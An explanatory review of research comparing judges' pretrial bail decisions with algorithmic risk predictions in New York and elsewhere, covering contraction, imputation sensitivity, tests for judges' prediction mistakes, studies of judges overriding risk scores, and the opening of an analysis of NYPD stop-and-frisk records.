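The algorithm had predicted that 62.6% of this group would miss a court date. The actual rate may have been lower because judges had jailed the riskiest members of the group, or because the algorithm overestimates the highest risks. In either case, these defendants were very risky for a court where 15% of those released miss a date, and the information that identified them was available at the hearing.

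This doesn't yet prove that the judges made a prediction error. A judge might know that a defendant will probably miss court and still think jail is worse. But a judge with that high a threshold should jail only people who are even riskier. New York's judges jailed 26.4% of all defendants, and nearly all of these came from outside the riskiest 1%. Perhaps the judges saw something alarming about them that the file doesn't record. Nobody can observe whether the jailed defendants would have missed court if released, so one judge's cases can't show whether that judge made a prediction error. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared different judges.

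### Contraction, step by step

Contraction comes from *The Selective Labels Problem*, which also tried it on health care and insurance data. It works as follows.

1. Find the most lenient judge, or group of judges, and take all of their cases. Call the number of cases *N*.
2. Keep the defendants they released, whose outcomes are known. Call the number of these *L*.
3. Rank those *L* people by the algorithm's predicted risk, highest first.
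4. Choose a target release rate *r*, no higher than *L*/*N*. Detain people from the top of the list until only *rN* are still free. This takes *L* − *rN* extra detentions.
5. Count the failures to appear among the people still free, and divide by *N*.
6. Compare the result with the failure rate of stricter judges who really did release a share *r* of their defendants.

In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next most lenient fifth released 76.3%, or 6.6 percentage points fewer. For every 1,000 cases, then, *N* is 1,000, *L* is 829 and *rN* is 763. Of the 829 people the lenient judges released, the algorithm detains 66. No outcomes need to be imputed, because the court file shows whether each of the 829 came to court, and someone in jail cannot miss a court date.

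The comparison in the last step is fair only if lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared judges who sat in the same borough and courthouse, in the same month of the same year, and on the same day of the week. For example, a judge who worked Mondays in Brooklyn in February 2009 was compared with others who worked there on Mondays that month. The researchers used the 577 such groups with at least five judges, covering 313,601 cases, and sorted the judges within each group into fifths by release rate.

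They also checked whether the rota had actually mixed the cases. They calculated each defendant's expected failure rate from the file, then compared the rates for defendants assigned to lenient and strict judges in the same group. To see how large a difference could arise by luck, they shuffled the leniency labels 1,000 times. The real differences were similar to the shuffled ones. This check covers only what the file records, and for everything else the argument relies on the rota itself.

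Contraction also requires judges who differ in leniency, and the most lenient must have enough cases to give a stable estimate. It cannot evaluate any release rate above theirs. The most lenient fifth of New York judges released 82.9% of defendants, so contraction cannot estimate what would happen if 90% were released.

The comparison also doesn't test the algorithm on its own. The 171 people in every 1,000 whom the lenient judges jailed stay in jail throughout, even if the algorithm would have rated some of them as safe. Stricter judges are therefore compared with a combination of lenient judges and the algorithm. Researchers have kept working on these difficulties, and D’Amour credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with improving on the rules of thumb used for selective labels.

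### How the stricter judges compared

The second most lenient fifth of judges detained 66 more people per 1,000 than the most lenient fifth and reduced failures to appear by 9.9%. If the algorithm had chosen those 66 people, failures would have fallen by 20.1%. It could also have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by detaining only 28 more people per 1,000. The same pattern holds for the other fifths.

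| Judges | Extra detentions per 1,000 | Fall in failures | Fall if picked at random | Fall if picked by the algorithm | Extra detentions the algorithm needs to match the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | 66 | 9.9% | 8.0% | 20.1% | 28 |
| Third fifth | 96 | 13.7% | 11.6% | 26.9% | 42 |
| Fourth fifth | 135 | 20.6% | 16.3% | 34.9% | 68 |
| Strictest fifth | 223 | 30.7% | 26.9% | 49.8% | 112 |

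The random column shows the expected effect of jailing people by lottery. For example, jailing 66 of 829 people this way would remove about 8% of the failures. The judges' extra detentions reduced failures by only two to four percentage points more than a lottery would have. Averaged over the four stricter groups, judges jailed an extra 130 people per 1,000 and reduced failures by 18.7%. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing an extra 63, or a 32.9% reduction by jailing an extra 130.

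The stricter judges did worse than they could have because they detained people from across the risk distribution. The second fifth of judges could have made all 66 of their extra detentions by jailing every defendant in the riskiest 12% whom the lenient judges had released. Only about 22 of the 66 came from that group.

This comparison counts the failures that actually occurred in the judges' courts, so it already reflects anything they noticed that the file leaves out. If the other 44 had been more dangerous than their records suggested, as a judge might argue, failures should have fallen by more than they did. The remaining defence is that the stricter judges were pursuing some goal besides attendance.

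### Whether the lenient judges deserve the credit

The algorithm's results in this comparison build on the lenient judges' decisions. If those judges were unusually good at spotting danger that the case file doesn't show, they would already have removed the most dangerous defendants from the pool, and the algorithm's results would partly reflect their skill. A court that adopted the algorithm would not gain that skill.

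Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the most lenient fifth of judges had a special talent for releasing people who were safer than their records suggested. They trained a new model only on people these judges released. If the judges had this talent, the model would predict too few failures among people released by stricter judges. Its predictions were about right for all four stricter groups, at every level of risk.

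The result also suggests that the stricter judges' screening did not pick up real danger missing from the file. They screen out more people, so if it had, the people they released should have been safer than people with the same records whom lenient judges released. The model would then have predicted too many failures among them, but it didn't. In principle, lenient judges could have offset this difference by screening out fewer people but choosing them better. The two effects would have to cancel in all four groups and across the whole range of risk, which seems unlikely.

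A second test used the fact that the same judge releases more people in some months and courthouses than in others. The researchers reasoned that if judges were responding to useful information outside the file, people released when a judge was more lenient than usual should fail less often than their records predict. They found no such relationship (a coefficient of 0.012, with a standard error of 0.012).

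This second test is weaker than it looks because two opposite effects could cancel out and produce a result of zero. A judge might release more people one month because that month's defendants seem safer in person, which would lower the failure rate, as the researchers expected. But a judge who had become more lenient would release people who seemed more dangerous, which would raise it.

### Letting the algorithm decide every case

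Contraction can only put more people in jail, which few bail reformers want, but Kleinberg and colleagues consider a policy that works this way. They compare it to a car's lane-departure warning. The court's computer would warn a judge who was about to release someone above a certain predicted risk. If judges obeyed every warning, detaining one more person in every 100 would reduce failures by nearly 5%. At a threshold of 39.7% predicted risk, their detention rate would rise by 2.9 percentage points and failures would fall by 11.8%.

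Their more ambitious policy is re-ranking, which they compare to an autopilot. The algorithm ranks all defendants by predicted risk, including those the judges jailed, and releases them in order, starting with the lowest risk, until it reaches a chosen release rate. To simulate this, the researchers used 40% of the working sample to train the model that ranks defendants, another 40% to train a separate model that fills in missing outcomes, and the last 20% to run the simulation. The separation matters because a single model that wrongly rated some group as safe would release its members and then fill in good behaviour for them, so the simulation would miss the error.

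For each defendant the algorithm released, the simulation used the real outcome if a judge had also released them and the imputed outcome if a judge had jailed them. The results per 1,000 defendants were as follows.

| | Released | Detained | Fail to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 736 | 264 | 113 |
| Algorithm, at the judges' release rate | 736 | 264 | 85 |
| Algorithm, at the judges' failure rate | 847 | 153 | 113 |

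The algorithm would reduce missed court dates by about 25% at the judges' detention rate, or reduce detention by about 42% at the judges' rate of missed court dates. Because each comparison holds one measure equal, neither requires deciding how many missed court dates are worth one person's time in jail. The algorithm also did better than each of the 25 judges with the most cases, so a few bad judges don't account for the result.

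The researchers considered whether the algorithm had an unfair advantage. A judge facing a full jail may have to release people they would rather hold, while the simulated algorithm was not limited by the space available on a given day. They therefore made the algorithm match the judges' release rate in each borough in each quarter of the year. Its failure rate at the judges' release rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6% of all defendants. In case the patterns it relied on were short-lived, they also trained it on cases up to the end of 2012 and tested it on early 2013, and it did as well as before.

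### How much depends on the imputed outcomes

Imputation understates failures if judges make good use of information that is missing from the data. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of judges who never release a young person with a gang tattoo, when the data don't record tattoos.

Part of the gain does not depend on imputed outcomes. At a fixed release rate, re-ranking defendants amounts to a series of swaps, in which the algorithm jails someone the judge released and frees someone the judge jailed. Court records show what the first person did after release, so only the second person's outcome has to be imputed. When the researchers separated the two halves of the swaps, they found that most of the reduction in failures came from jailing people the judges had released. Some of the people the algorithm freed were of above-average risk, and those swaps were worthwhile only because the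 people it jailed were much riskier.

That reassurance applies mainly to the 25% reduction in failures. To lower detention from 264 to 153 per 1,000, the algorithm has to free at least 111 people whom judges had jailed, and the file doesn't show what any of them would have done if released.

The researchers then assumed that some of the jailed defendants were progressively more dangerous than imputation suggests. At each level of predicted risk, they kept the predicted failure rate for defendants up to the share that the most lenient fifth of judges released, since that rate had proved accurate for people those judges let go. For defendants beyond that share, they multiplied the rate by a number, α (alpha), and capped the result at 100%.

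For example, suppose 100 defendants have a predicted failure rate of 20%, and the average judge releases 70 of them while the most lenient judges release 85. If the algorithm releases all 100, imputation predicts 20 failures. If α is 2, the 15 defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain fail 40% of the time, and the total rises to 23. In the worst case, all 15 fail and the total is 32.

| Risk of the extra people released | Fewer failures, at the judges' release rate | Fewer people detained, at the judges' failure rate |
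|---|---|---|
| As predicted (α = 1) | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| 1.5 times as high | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| Twice as high | 21.2% | 34.9% |
| Three times as high | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| All certain to fail | 14.4% | 18.5% |

By these figures, 58% of the reduction in failures and 44% of the reduction in detention remain in the worst case. However, the working paper also gives the underlying rates, and in the worst case they don't match the percentages. By those rates, failures fall from 11.3% to 10.5% of all defendants, a reduction of about 7.5%, and detention falls from 26.4% to 23.4%, a reduction of about 11%. If the rates are correct, less than a third of each gain remains. The algorithm does better than the judges on either set of numbers, but by a much smaller margin on the underlying rates.

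Calling this calculation a "worst case" also slightly overstates how pessimistic it is. Unlike the bounds from the data alone, it assumes certain failure only for defendants whom even the most lenient judges would detain. For the rest, it relies on the rota having given judges comparable cases. That is reasonable, given how well the model trained on lenient judges' cases performed elsewhere, but anyone who doubts that the cases are comparable should doubt this calculation too.

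For moderate values of α, the conclusion hardly depends on such details. Even if the extra people released were three times as likely to miss court as predicted from their records, about 70% of both of the algorithm's gains would remain.

### The predicted judge

To find out why judges did worse, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model on the same recorded features to predict whether a judge would release the defendant. This "predicted judge" used no information about who came to court, so its predictions reflect only what judges usually do with a given kind of record.

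Real judges' decisions differ from a model's predictions of them whenever something outside the case file affects the judge. This could be a useful cue, such as a relative who promises to bring the defendant back, or a distraction, such as the defendant's clothes or the judge's mood. If the useful cues outweigh the distractions, real judges should do better than a model that ignores both.

The researchers ran contraction again, starting with the people released by the most lenient judges and detaining those with the highest predicted chance of being jailed by a judge. With 66 extra detentions per 1,000, the predicted judge would have reduced failures to appear by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% for the second fifth of real judges. It could have matched their reduction with 47 extra detentions per 1,000. In the comparison with the strictest fifth, it would have reduced failures by 39.9%, compared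 with 30.7% for those judges. Imitating judges achieved roughly half the improvement that came from directly predicting failure to appear.

One possible explanation is the wisdom of crowds. A model trained on many judges averages out their quirks, so it might beat each of them even if every judge uses private information sensibly. The researchers therefore built a separate model of each judge who had at least 5,000 cases, and these models also outperformed the real decisions. The psychologist Robyn Dawes had discussed this kind of result in a 1971 article on graduate admissions, under the name "judgmental bootstrapping".

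This implies that judges would predict attendance better if they stuck more closely to their own usual practice. Some of what they notice in the courtroom may still be useful. A judge who correctly senses danger in one case but is misled by appearances in several others would also do worse than a model that predicts the judge's decisions. Some departures from usual practice may also have had nothing to do with attendance, such as when a judge wanted to protect a victim.

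### Forty other counties

To test whether the result held outside New York, Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the analysis with Justice Department data on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. Because most of these counties let judges consider public safety, the algorithm predicted pretrial misconduct, defined as failure to appear or rearrest.

Judges in these counties released 61.6% of defendants, and 30.6% of those released committed misconduct. Among the riskiest 1%, judges released 52.5%, and 76.6% of those missed court or were arrested again. Re-ranking defendants by predicted risk would have reduced misconduct by 18.8% at the same release rate. At the same rate of misconduct, it would have reduced detention by 24.5%, from about 38% of defendants to 29%. The researchers required the algorithm to match the judges' release rate within each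 county and year, so it couldn't gain by releasing more defendants in less violent counties and detaining more in violent ones. A model that predicted the judges' decisions again did better than the judges themselves.

This replication makes it unlikely that the New York result is a local accident, but it is weaker evidence because the national data don't identify the judges. The researchers therefore could not use contraction or check whether lenient judges' cases support the imputed outcomes, so the 18.8% and 24.5% figures depend on imputation without the safeguards available in New York.

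The gains were larger in New York even though judges there already had a risk score. That score came from a six-item checklist that was not very informative. Among people arrested for felonies, 16% of those it did not recommend for release failed to appear, compared with 11% overall. Judges also seem to have given the checklist only modest weight.

### Bail amounts and obedient judges

Because the study treats bail as a choice between release and detention, some decisions that look like misjudgments of a defendant's risk could be misjudgments of how much the defendant can pay. A judge might set bail high to keep a dangerous defendant in jail, but the defendant might find the money.

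Judges might release high-risk defendants because they misjudge how much bail those defendants can pay. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues looked only at people released without bail, whose release didn't depend on what they could pay. The riskiest 1% of this group failed to appear 59.2% of the time, slightly more than the 56.3% for the riskiest 1% of all released defendants. Misjudging what people can pay therefore doesn't explain why judges release such risky people.

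Money bail causes a separate problem for re-ranking because people who have paid it have an extra reason to appear in court. When the simulation frees a jailed defendant, it assigns the failure rate of similar people whom judges released, some of whom had paid bail. This assumes that the algorithm could find release terms that work as well for the people judges had jailed. Contraction doesn't require this assumption because it never frees anyone.

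The simulations assume that judges follow every recommendation the algorithm makes. Kleinberg and colleagues don't expect this to happen, and they present the algorithm as an aid to judges, not a replacement. The gains could disappear or grow depending on which recommendations judges overrule. The researchers say that only pilot programmes in real courts could show the actual effect.

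## Judges' prediction errors and their overrides of algorithms

Kleinberg and colleagues mostly compared groups of judges, so their results don't show how many individual judges predicted badly, or whether some had goals besides court attendance. Two later studies use the assignment of cases to study judges individually. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asked whether any reasonable set of goals could justify each judge's decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether judges who had an algorithm's recommendation made better or worse decisions when they overrode it.

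### A test for misranking

Suppose a judge releases everyone whose risk of missing court seems below some limit and jails everyone else. Researchers don't know this limit, which depends on how the judge weighs a missed court date against time in jail. But if the judge estimates risk correctly, everyone released is below the limit and everyone jailed is above it, so no group of released defendants should miss court at a higher rate than any group of jailed defendants would have if released. This is true whatever the judge noticed in the courtroom, because an accurate judge has already taken it into account.

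Rambachan's test checks whether a judge breaks this rule. For the jailed group, it uses the highest failure rate consistent with the outcomes of similar people whom other judges released.

For example, a judge sees 100 defendants with fairly good records, jails 20 and releases 80, of whom 8 miss court. The most lenient judges in the same courthouse jail only 5 of every 100 such defendants, and 11 of the 95 they release miss court. If every judge released all 100, at most 16 would miss court, because the 5 that the lenient judges jailed could add no more than 5 to the 11. The first judge released 8 of those 16, so at most 8 of the 20 people that judge jailed, or 40%, would have missed court. The same judge also sees 100 defendants with worse records and releases 50, of whom 25, or 50%, miss court. Jailing some of these 50 instead of the same number of the 20 would reduce missed court appearances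 without jailing more people.

A judge might reasonably set different limits for different defendants, such as tolerating more risk from a 19-year-old than from a 40-year-old. To allow for this, the researcher lists the characteristics that may affect the limit and compares only defendants who share them. The list can't include everything in the file. Rambachan proves that if it does, the judge's decisions can always be explained by preference, provided that the jailed defendants could have been at least as risky as the released ones with the same records. The test also fails if the researcher assumes nothing about what the jailed defendants' failure rate would have been, since a judge with perfect private information could then have made the same decisions.

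### New York's 25 busiest judges

Rambachan applied the test to the New York records that Kleinberg and colleagues had used, and the figures here come from a 2022 draft. The sample contains about 569,000 cases with Black or white defendants. The test covers the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. Even so, a typical combination of recorded features appears only about four times, so Rambachan sorted defendants into ten groups by predicted risk, using a model trained on people whom other judges had released. The test compares people each judge released from the five riskiest groups with people that judge jailed from the five safest.

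| Characteristics that may affect the judge's limit | Judges who fail the test | Judges who fail after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age (25 or under, or older) | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

Without the correction, testing 25 judges would probably flag one or two by luck. The correction keeps the chance of wrongly flagging even one judge at 5%. Rambachan's headline claim that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes comes from the smallest corrected count, 5 of 25.

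That figure covers only the 25 busiest of the 265 judges in the sample. It is also a minimum, because the test makes assumptions favorable to judges about everyone they jailed, so a judge can pass it and still predict badly.

The judges who failed Rambachan's test made their largest errors with defendants in the riskiest and safest fifths. They treated the two extremes as more alike than they were, which Rambachan calls underreaction. For instance, if one group would miss court 20% of the time and another 80%, a judge who underreacts might treat the risks as 33% and 67%. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants.

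Rambachan got similar results when the outcome was either failure to appear or a new arrest. Another version allowed for judges not knowing who can pay the money bail they set. At least 32% of the judges failed that version, so treating bail as a simple choice between release and jail doesn't explain the result.

The main weakness is the list of characteristics that may affect a judge's limit. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), a plainer report on the same analysis, gives the example of family circumstances, which the data don't record. Suppose judges are reluctant to jail people who care for young children, and those people also miss court more often. Judges would then knowingly release some high-risk defendants, and the test would count these releases as mistakes. An unrecorded trait could explain the results only if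 it both raised the risk of failure and made the judge more reluctant to jail the person.

The assignment of cases is also somewhat in doubt, because Rambachan found that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants in every subgroup except young Black defendants. The differences there were small, but the check matters for this subgroup because most of the largest errors involved Black defendants. Rambachan and Ludwig add that all the cases predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges can set bail.

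### Judges who can see a score

In a 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city was among the first places in the United States to adopt a pretrial risk score. Its algorithm adds up points for items such as age, prior arrests and pending charges. It recommends detention for about 16% of defendants, those in the highest of six categories for risk of a new arrest.

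Judges may override the recommendation for any reason, and they did so in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the people the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

These judges had little contact with defendants. They usually decided beforehand from a written report, then announced the decision over a video link in a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report contains details that aren't used in the score, including the defendant's address, whether they have a telephone, a description of the alleged offence and any warning from a pretrial officer. Most of the information that these judges had and the algorithm lacked was therefore on paper. The results might be different in a court where judges question defendants at length.

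### Separating skill from leniency

A judge can override the algorithm while agreeing with it about who is risky. For example, a judge who thinks the city jails too many people may accept the algorithm's ranking completely but release higher-risk people too. More of the people this judge releases will probably get into trouble, but that reflects a preference about jail and isn't evidence about the judge's skill at predicting risk.

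Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they ask what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is

Δ = (misconduct rate among people the judge released) − (misconduct rate among people the algorithm would have released)

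Misconduct here covers both missed court dates and new arrests. Δ is positive when a judge ranks defendants less accurately than the algorithm and negative when the judge ranks them more accurately. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking has a Δ of zero, even if the judge prefers a different release rate.

Unlike contraction, this comparison lets the algorithm release people whom the judge jailed, so it needs outcomes that the court never observed.

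### Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone

To fill that gap, Angelova and colleagues use differences between judges. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used a closely related method to estimate misconduct risk by race. The following example uses invented numbers to show how Angelova and colleagues' method works for a judge who releases 80% of defendants.

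1. Find the score that 80% of defendants fall at or below. These are the people the algorithm would release, so its misconduct rate is the rate this whole group would have if released.
2. For every judge in the court, take only the defendants in this group. Record what share of them the judge released, and what share of those released committed misconduct.
3. Plot one point per judge and draw the straight line that fits the points best.
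4. Extend the line to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released the whole group would see its true misconduct rate, because the rota gives every judge similar defendants.

| Share of the low-score group released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11.0% |
| 85% | 11.5% |
| 90% | 12.0% |
| 95% | 12.5% |
| 100% (extended) | 13.0% |

In this example, the algorithm's misconduct rate would be 13%. If 16% of the people the judge released committed misconduct, Δ would be 3 percentage points. The researchers repeat the steps at many scores to compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate.

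The extension is usually short, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. In the real data, the method gives a misconduct rate of 13.8% for all the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and 14.7% for all defendants, including those with the highest scores.

### How the judges did

Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, figures they kept in the journal version. Letting the algorithm decide at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 offences and missed court dates a year.

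The researchers also compared judges with a lottery that released the same share of defendants at random. They estimate that 69% of judges did worse than the lottery, and on that basis they say that most judges' overrides are no better than chance.

The second result is much less certain. Judges released about 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, which is roughly 13.2 people per 100 defendants. The extended line implies that 14.7 per 100 would have committed misconduct if judges had released everyone. The 17 per 100 who stayed in jail would therefore have added only about 1.5 cases, a rate of 9%. This implies that judges jailed people who were much safer than those they released, although the jailed defendants had longer criminal records. That could be true, but the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true value were two standard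 errors higher, at 16.7%, the jailed defendants would have had a misconduct rate of about 21%, and judges would on average have done better than a lottery.

The same numbers explain the working paper's surprising remark that the city could lower its misconduct rate by releasing everybody. The rate among released people would fall from 15.9% to 14.7%, but more people would be free, so the number committing misconduct would rise from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants.

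### How much the results depend on the assumptions

The method's main assumptions are that the line can be extended reliably, that judges see similar defendants, and that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. Angelova and colleagues varied each one.

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Curve that follows nearby points, not a straight line | 98% | 92% |
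| No adjustment for when the judge worked | 97% | 41% |
| Failure to appear only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrest only | 89% | 84% |
| New arrest for a violent offence only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |

The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm is high in every row. The share who did worse than a lottery varies too much to be reliable, from 20% to 92%. That share is lowest for failure to appear, the outcome that New York's judges are supposed to consider.

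The main risk with the straight line is that lenient judges might also be more skilled. They would then release unusually safe people, and a line through their results could end too low. To address this, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and used worst-case and best-case values for the remaining defendants. Between 87% and 90% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The range is narrow because at low scores at least one judge usually released everybody. When the researchers ignored the assignment of judges and used only worst-case and best-case values for everyone in jail, the share could have been anything from 0% to 98%, so nearly all the evidence comes from comparing judges with each other.

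The assignment of cases to judges looks sound. About 60 judges staffed the court around the clock in rotation, and defendants assigned to different judges at similar times had similar recorded characteristics. But the adjustment for time assumes that a judge who is lenient on one shift is also lenient on others.

The law in this city is unusually helpful for studying judges' goals, because it lets judges consider a defendant's circumstances only as far as they bear on the risk of misconduct, and officials tell them so explicitly. Judges may still have other aims, such as preventing violence more than missed court dates, but they did no better when the researchers counted only violent offences. They might also be reluctant to jail certain kinds of people, but when the researchers analysed defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse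 than the algorithm in every group. These results don't rule out mercy towards individuals for reasons that no file records, and neither does Rambachan's test.

The estimates of 90% in this city and at least 20% in New York are compatible. Rambachan calculated a minimum by assuming the best about judges wherever the data allow it, while Angelova and colleagues made a best estimate by extending a line. Rambachan avoided this because the result can depend on the line's shape when no judge is extremely lenient.

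### What skilled judges did differently

The differences between judges seem to last. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges whose early cases predicted a misconduct rate one percentage point worse than the algorithm's had a rate 0.69 points worse, on average, in their later cases.

To find out what skilled judges did, the researchers divided the 62 judges into two groups. The "high-skill" group includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it is broader than the 10% who beat the algorithm, and some of its members probably did worse. As a group, these judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the remaining judges' rate was 3.5 points higher.

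The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for people with similar scores. They also gave similar weight to the factors that the algorithm uses. The groups didn't clearly differ in experience, sex, race, political party or whether they had a law degree. Police work was the only background factor on which they did, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

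The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacks. The researchers built a model of each group's usual decisions, like the "predicted judge" in New York. Low-skill judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as New York's judges had, while high-skill judges did better than theirs. This suggests that high-skill judges noticed something useful that wasn't in the algorithm's data.

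The reports give some idea of what the low-skill judges got wrong. With the score and other recorded factors held equal, they were 9 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, compared with 3 points for high-skill judges, although such an address does little to predict risk. Low-skill judges also gave too little weight to warnings from pretrial officers, which help predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay, while low-skill judges put more weight on race.

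Low-skill judges also reacted more strongly after hearing the case of a person arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case provides almost no information about the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. The release rate for all judges was back to normal by the fourth shift. With so few judges, the difference between the groups is suggestive but falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

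Part of high-skill judges' apparent skill at prediction may come from the release conditions they choose. They were 10 percentage points less likely than low-skill judges to set money bail, 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, these judges would have better results even if they ranked defendants no better than their colleagues. An algorithm that only sorts people into release and detention can't improve its results by choosing good conditions, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of conditions from skill at prediction.

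### How rule-like judges are

Judges may add value even when a simple model can predict their decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well simple rules describe judges' decisions in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The study used 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025, in which 21 magistrates chose between a personal bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, and a bond secured with money.

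For each magistrate, the researchers generated every small decision tree that predicted the decisions about as well as the best one. They then looked for cases that all of these trees got wrong. These made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's decisions. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of them, and every one had an explanation: a clerical error, charges in another county, or some detail the magistrate had mentioned but the data didn't include.

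With those cases set aside, trees with at most five questions in a row matched at least 85% of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. This is less impressive than it sounds because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so always predicting refusal would be about as accurate across the whole sample. Setting aside the cases that no tree could explain also makes the remaining ones easier to predict.

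When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, a magistrate made the same decision 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Their rules differed in specific ways. For example, one pair disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. In the mid-Atlantic city, high-skill and low-skill judges treated recorded factors alike on average, but averages for two groups can hide large differences between individual judges.

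Manchanda and colleagues didn't examine what defendants did after release, so we can't tell from their results whether an algorithm would do better than magistrates. A magistrate can consistently follow a rule that predicts risk badly. The study's results do show that replacing magistrates with models of their own decisions would require choosing which magistrate's rule to use.

### Whose decisions to automate

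The evidence from the mid-Atlantic city supports the claim that an algorithm, even a simple one, predicts better than the typical judge. The city's points score beat most judges even though they could see it. A machine learning model built with the method from the New York study reduced misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points, and it outperformed an estimated 95% of judges.

Rambachan's results suggest that this isn't enough reason to automate every decision. Rambachan used the New York data to simulate two policies for judges who had failed the test. In one, an algorithm makes all of their decisions. In the other, it decides only for the riskiest and safest defendants, where these judges made their largest errors, and the judge decides the rest. Rambachan scored each policy on both missed court dates and unnecessary detention, using the worst score possible given the missing outcomes.

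Automating decisions only for defendants at the extremes of predicted risk never lowered the worst-case score and sometimes improved it by 20%. Automating every decision could also improve the score, but it could lower it by as much as 25% when jailing someone who would have come to court was counted as about 0.3 to 0.8 times as bad as releasing someone who wouldn't. Rambachan suggests that these judges may know something useful about defendants of middling risk that the algorithm doesn't. Replacing judges who had passed the test could also lower the worst-case score. A policy with a better worst-case score might still do worse in practice, because the missing outcomes that are worst for one policy may not be worst for the other.

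A court could instead let only its most skilled judges override the algorithm, but those judges are hard to identify. Angelova and colleagues say that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show how well each one performs, even with more than three years of cases. They suggest giving judges regular feedback about which released defendants got into trouble, and adding to the algorithm the information that skilled judges use.

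## Stop-and-frisk records from New York

Most of the evidence that bail judges predict badly comes from comparing judges who are assigned similar defendants by rota. Police officers choose whom to stop, so researchers can't compare officers in the same way. But an officer who frisks someone for a weapon finds out immediately whether the suspicion was right, and has to record the result. In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) used New York's records to estimate how many stops the police could have skipped while still finding most of the weapons.

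### The form officers fill in

The New York Police Department (NYPD) requires officers to complete a form, the UF-250, after every stop they make on reasonable suspicion, and it publishes the answers once a year. Officers record the date, time and place, the stopped person's sex, race, age, height, weight and build, and the number of minutes they watched the person beforehand. They also note whether they were in uniform and whether they were responding to a radio call. They choose the suspected crime from a list of 113.

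Officers justify the stop by ticking boxes in two lists of ten. One list mostly covers how the person looked or behaved, with items such as "suspicious bulge", "furtive movements" and "fits description". The other covers surrounding circumstances, such as a witness report or a high-crime area. The copy of the form in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026), a paper on police use of force, also has boxes for the grounds for a frisk or search. Officers record whether they frisked, searched or arrested the person, and whether they found a weapon or drugs.

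Police reported over 680,000 stops in 2011, according to a department statement in the Queens Eagle article *NYPD units continued unconstitutional stops in 2025, federal monitor finds*. The law review article *No Runs, Few Hits, and Many Errors* counts nearly five million stops between 2004 and 2012. Goel and colleagues used the 2.9 million stops from 2008 to 2012. Officers frisked 56% of the people stopped and searched 9%. They arrested 6%, gave a summons to another 6% and let nearly everyone else go.

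### Estimating the chance of a weapon

Goel and colleagues focused on the 760,502 stops in which the officer's stated suspicion was criminal possession of a weapon. This was the most common suspected crime, accounting for about a quarter of all stops. These stops also have a clear test of success, because finding a weapon confirms the suspicion. An arrest is a less clear test because it might be for something unrelated, such as drugs, and depends more on the officer's discretion.

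They fitted a logistic regression to estimate the chance that a stop would turn up a weapon, using only information that an officer could have had just before making it. This included nearly everything on the form up to that point, plus the precinct and a local hit rate. (A hit here is a weapon stop in which the officer found a weapon.) The local hit rate is an average over the previous year's weapon stops, with more weight on nearby ones:

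local hit rate = Σ *wᵢyᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = exp(−*dᵢ*²/2)

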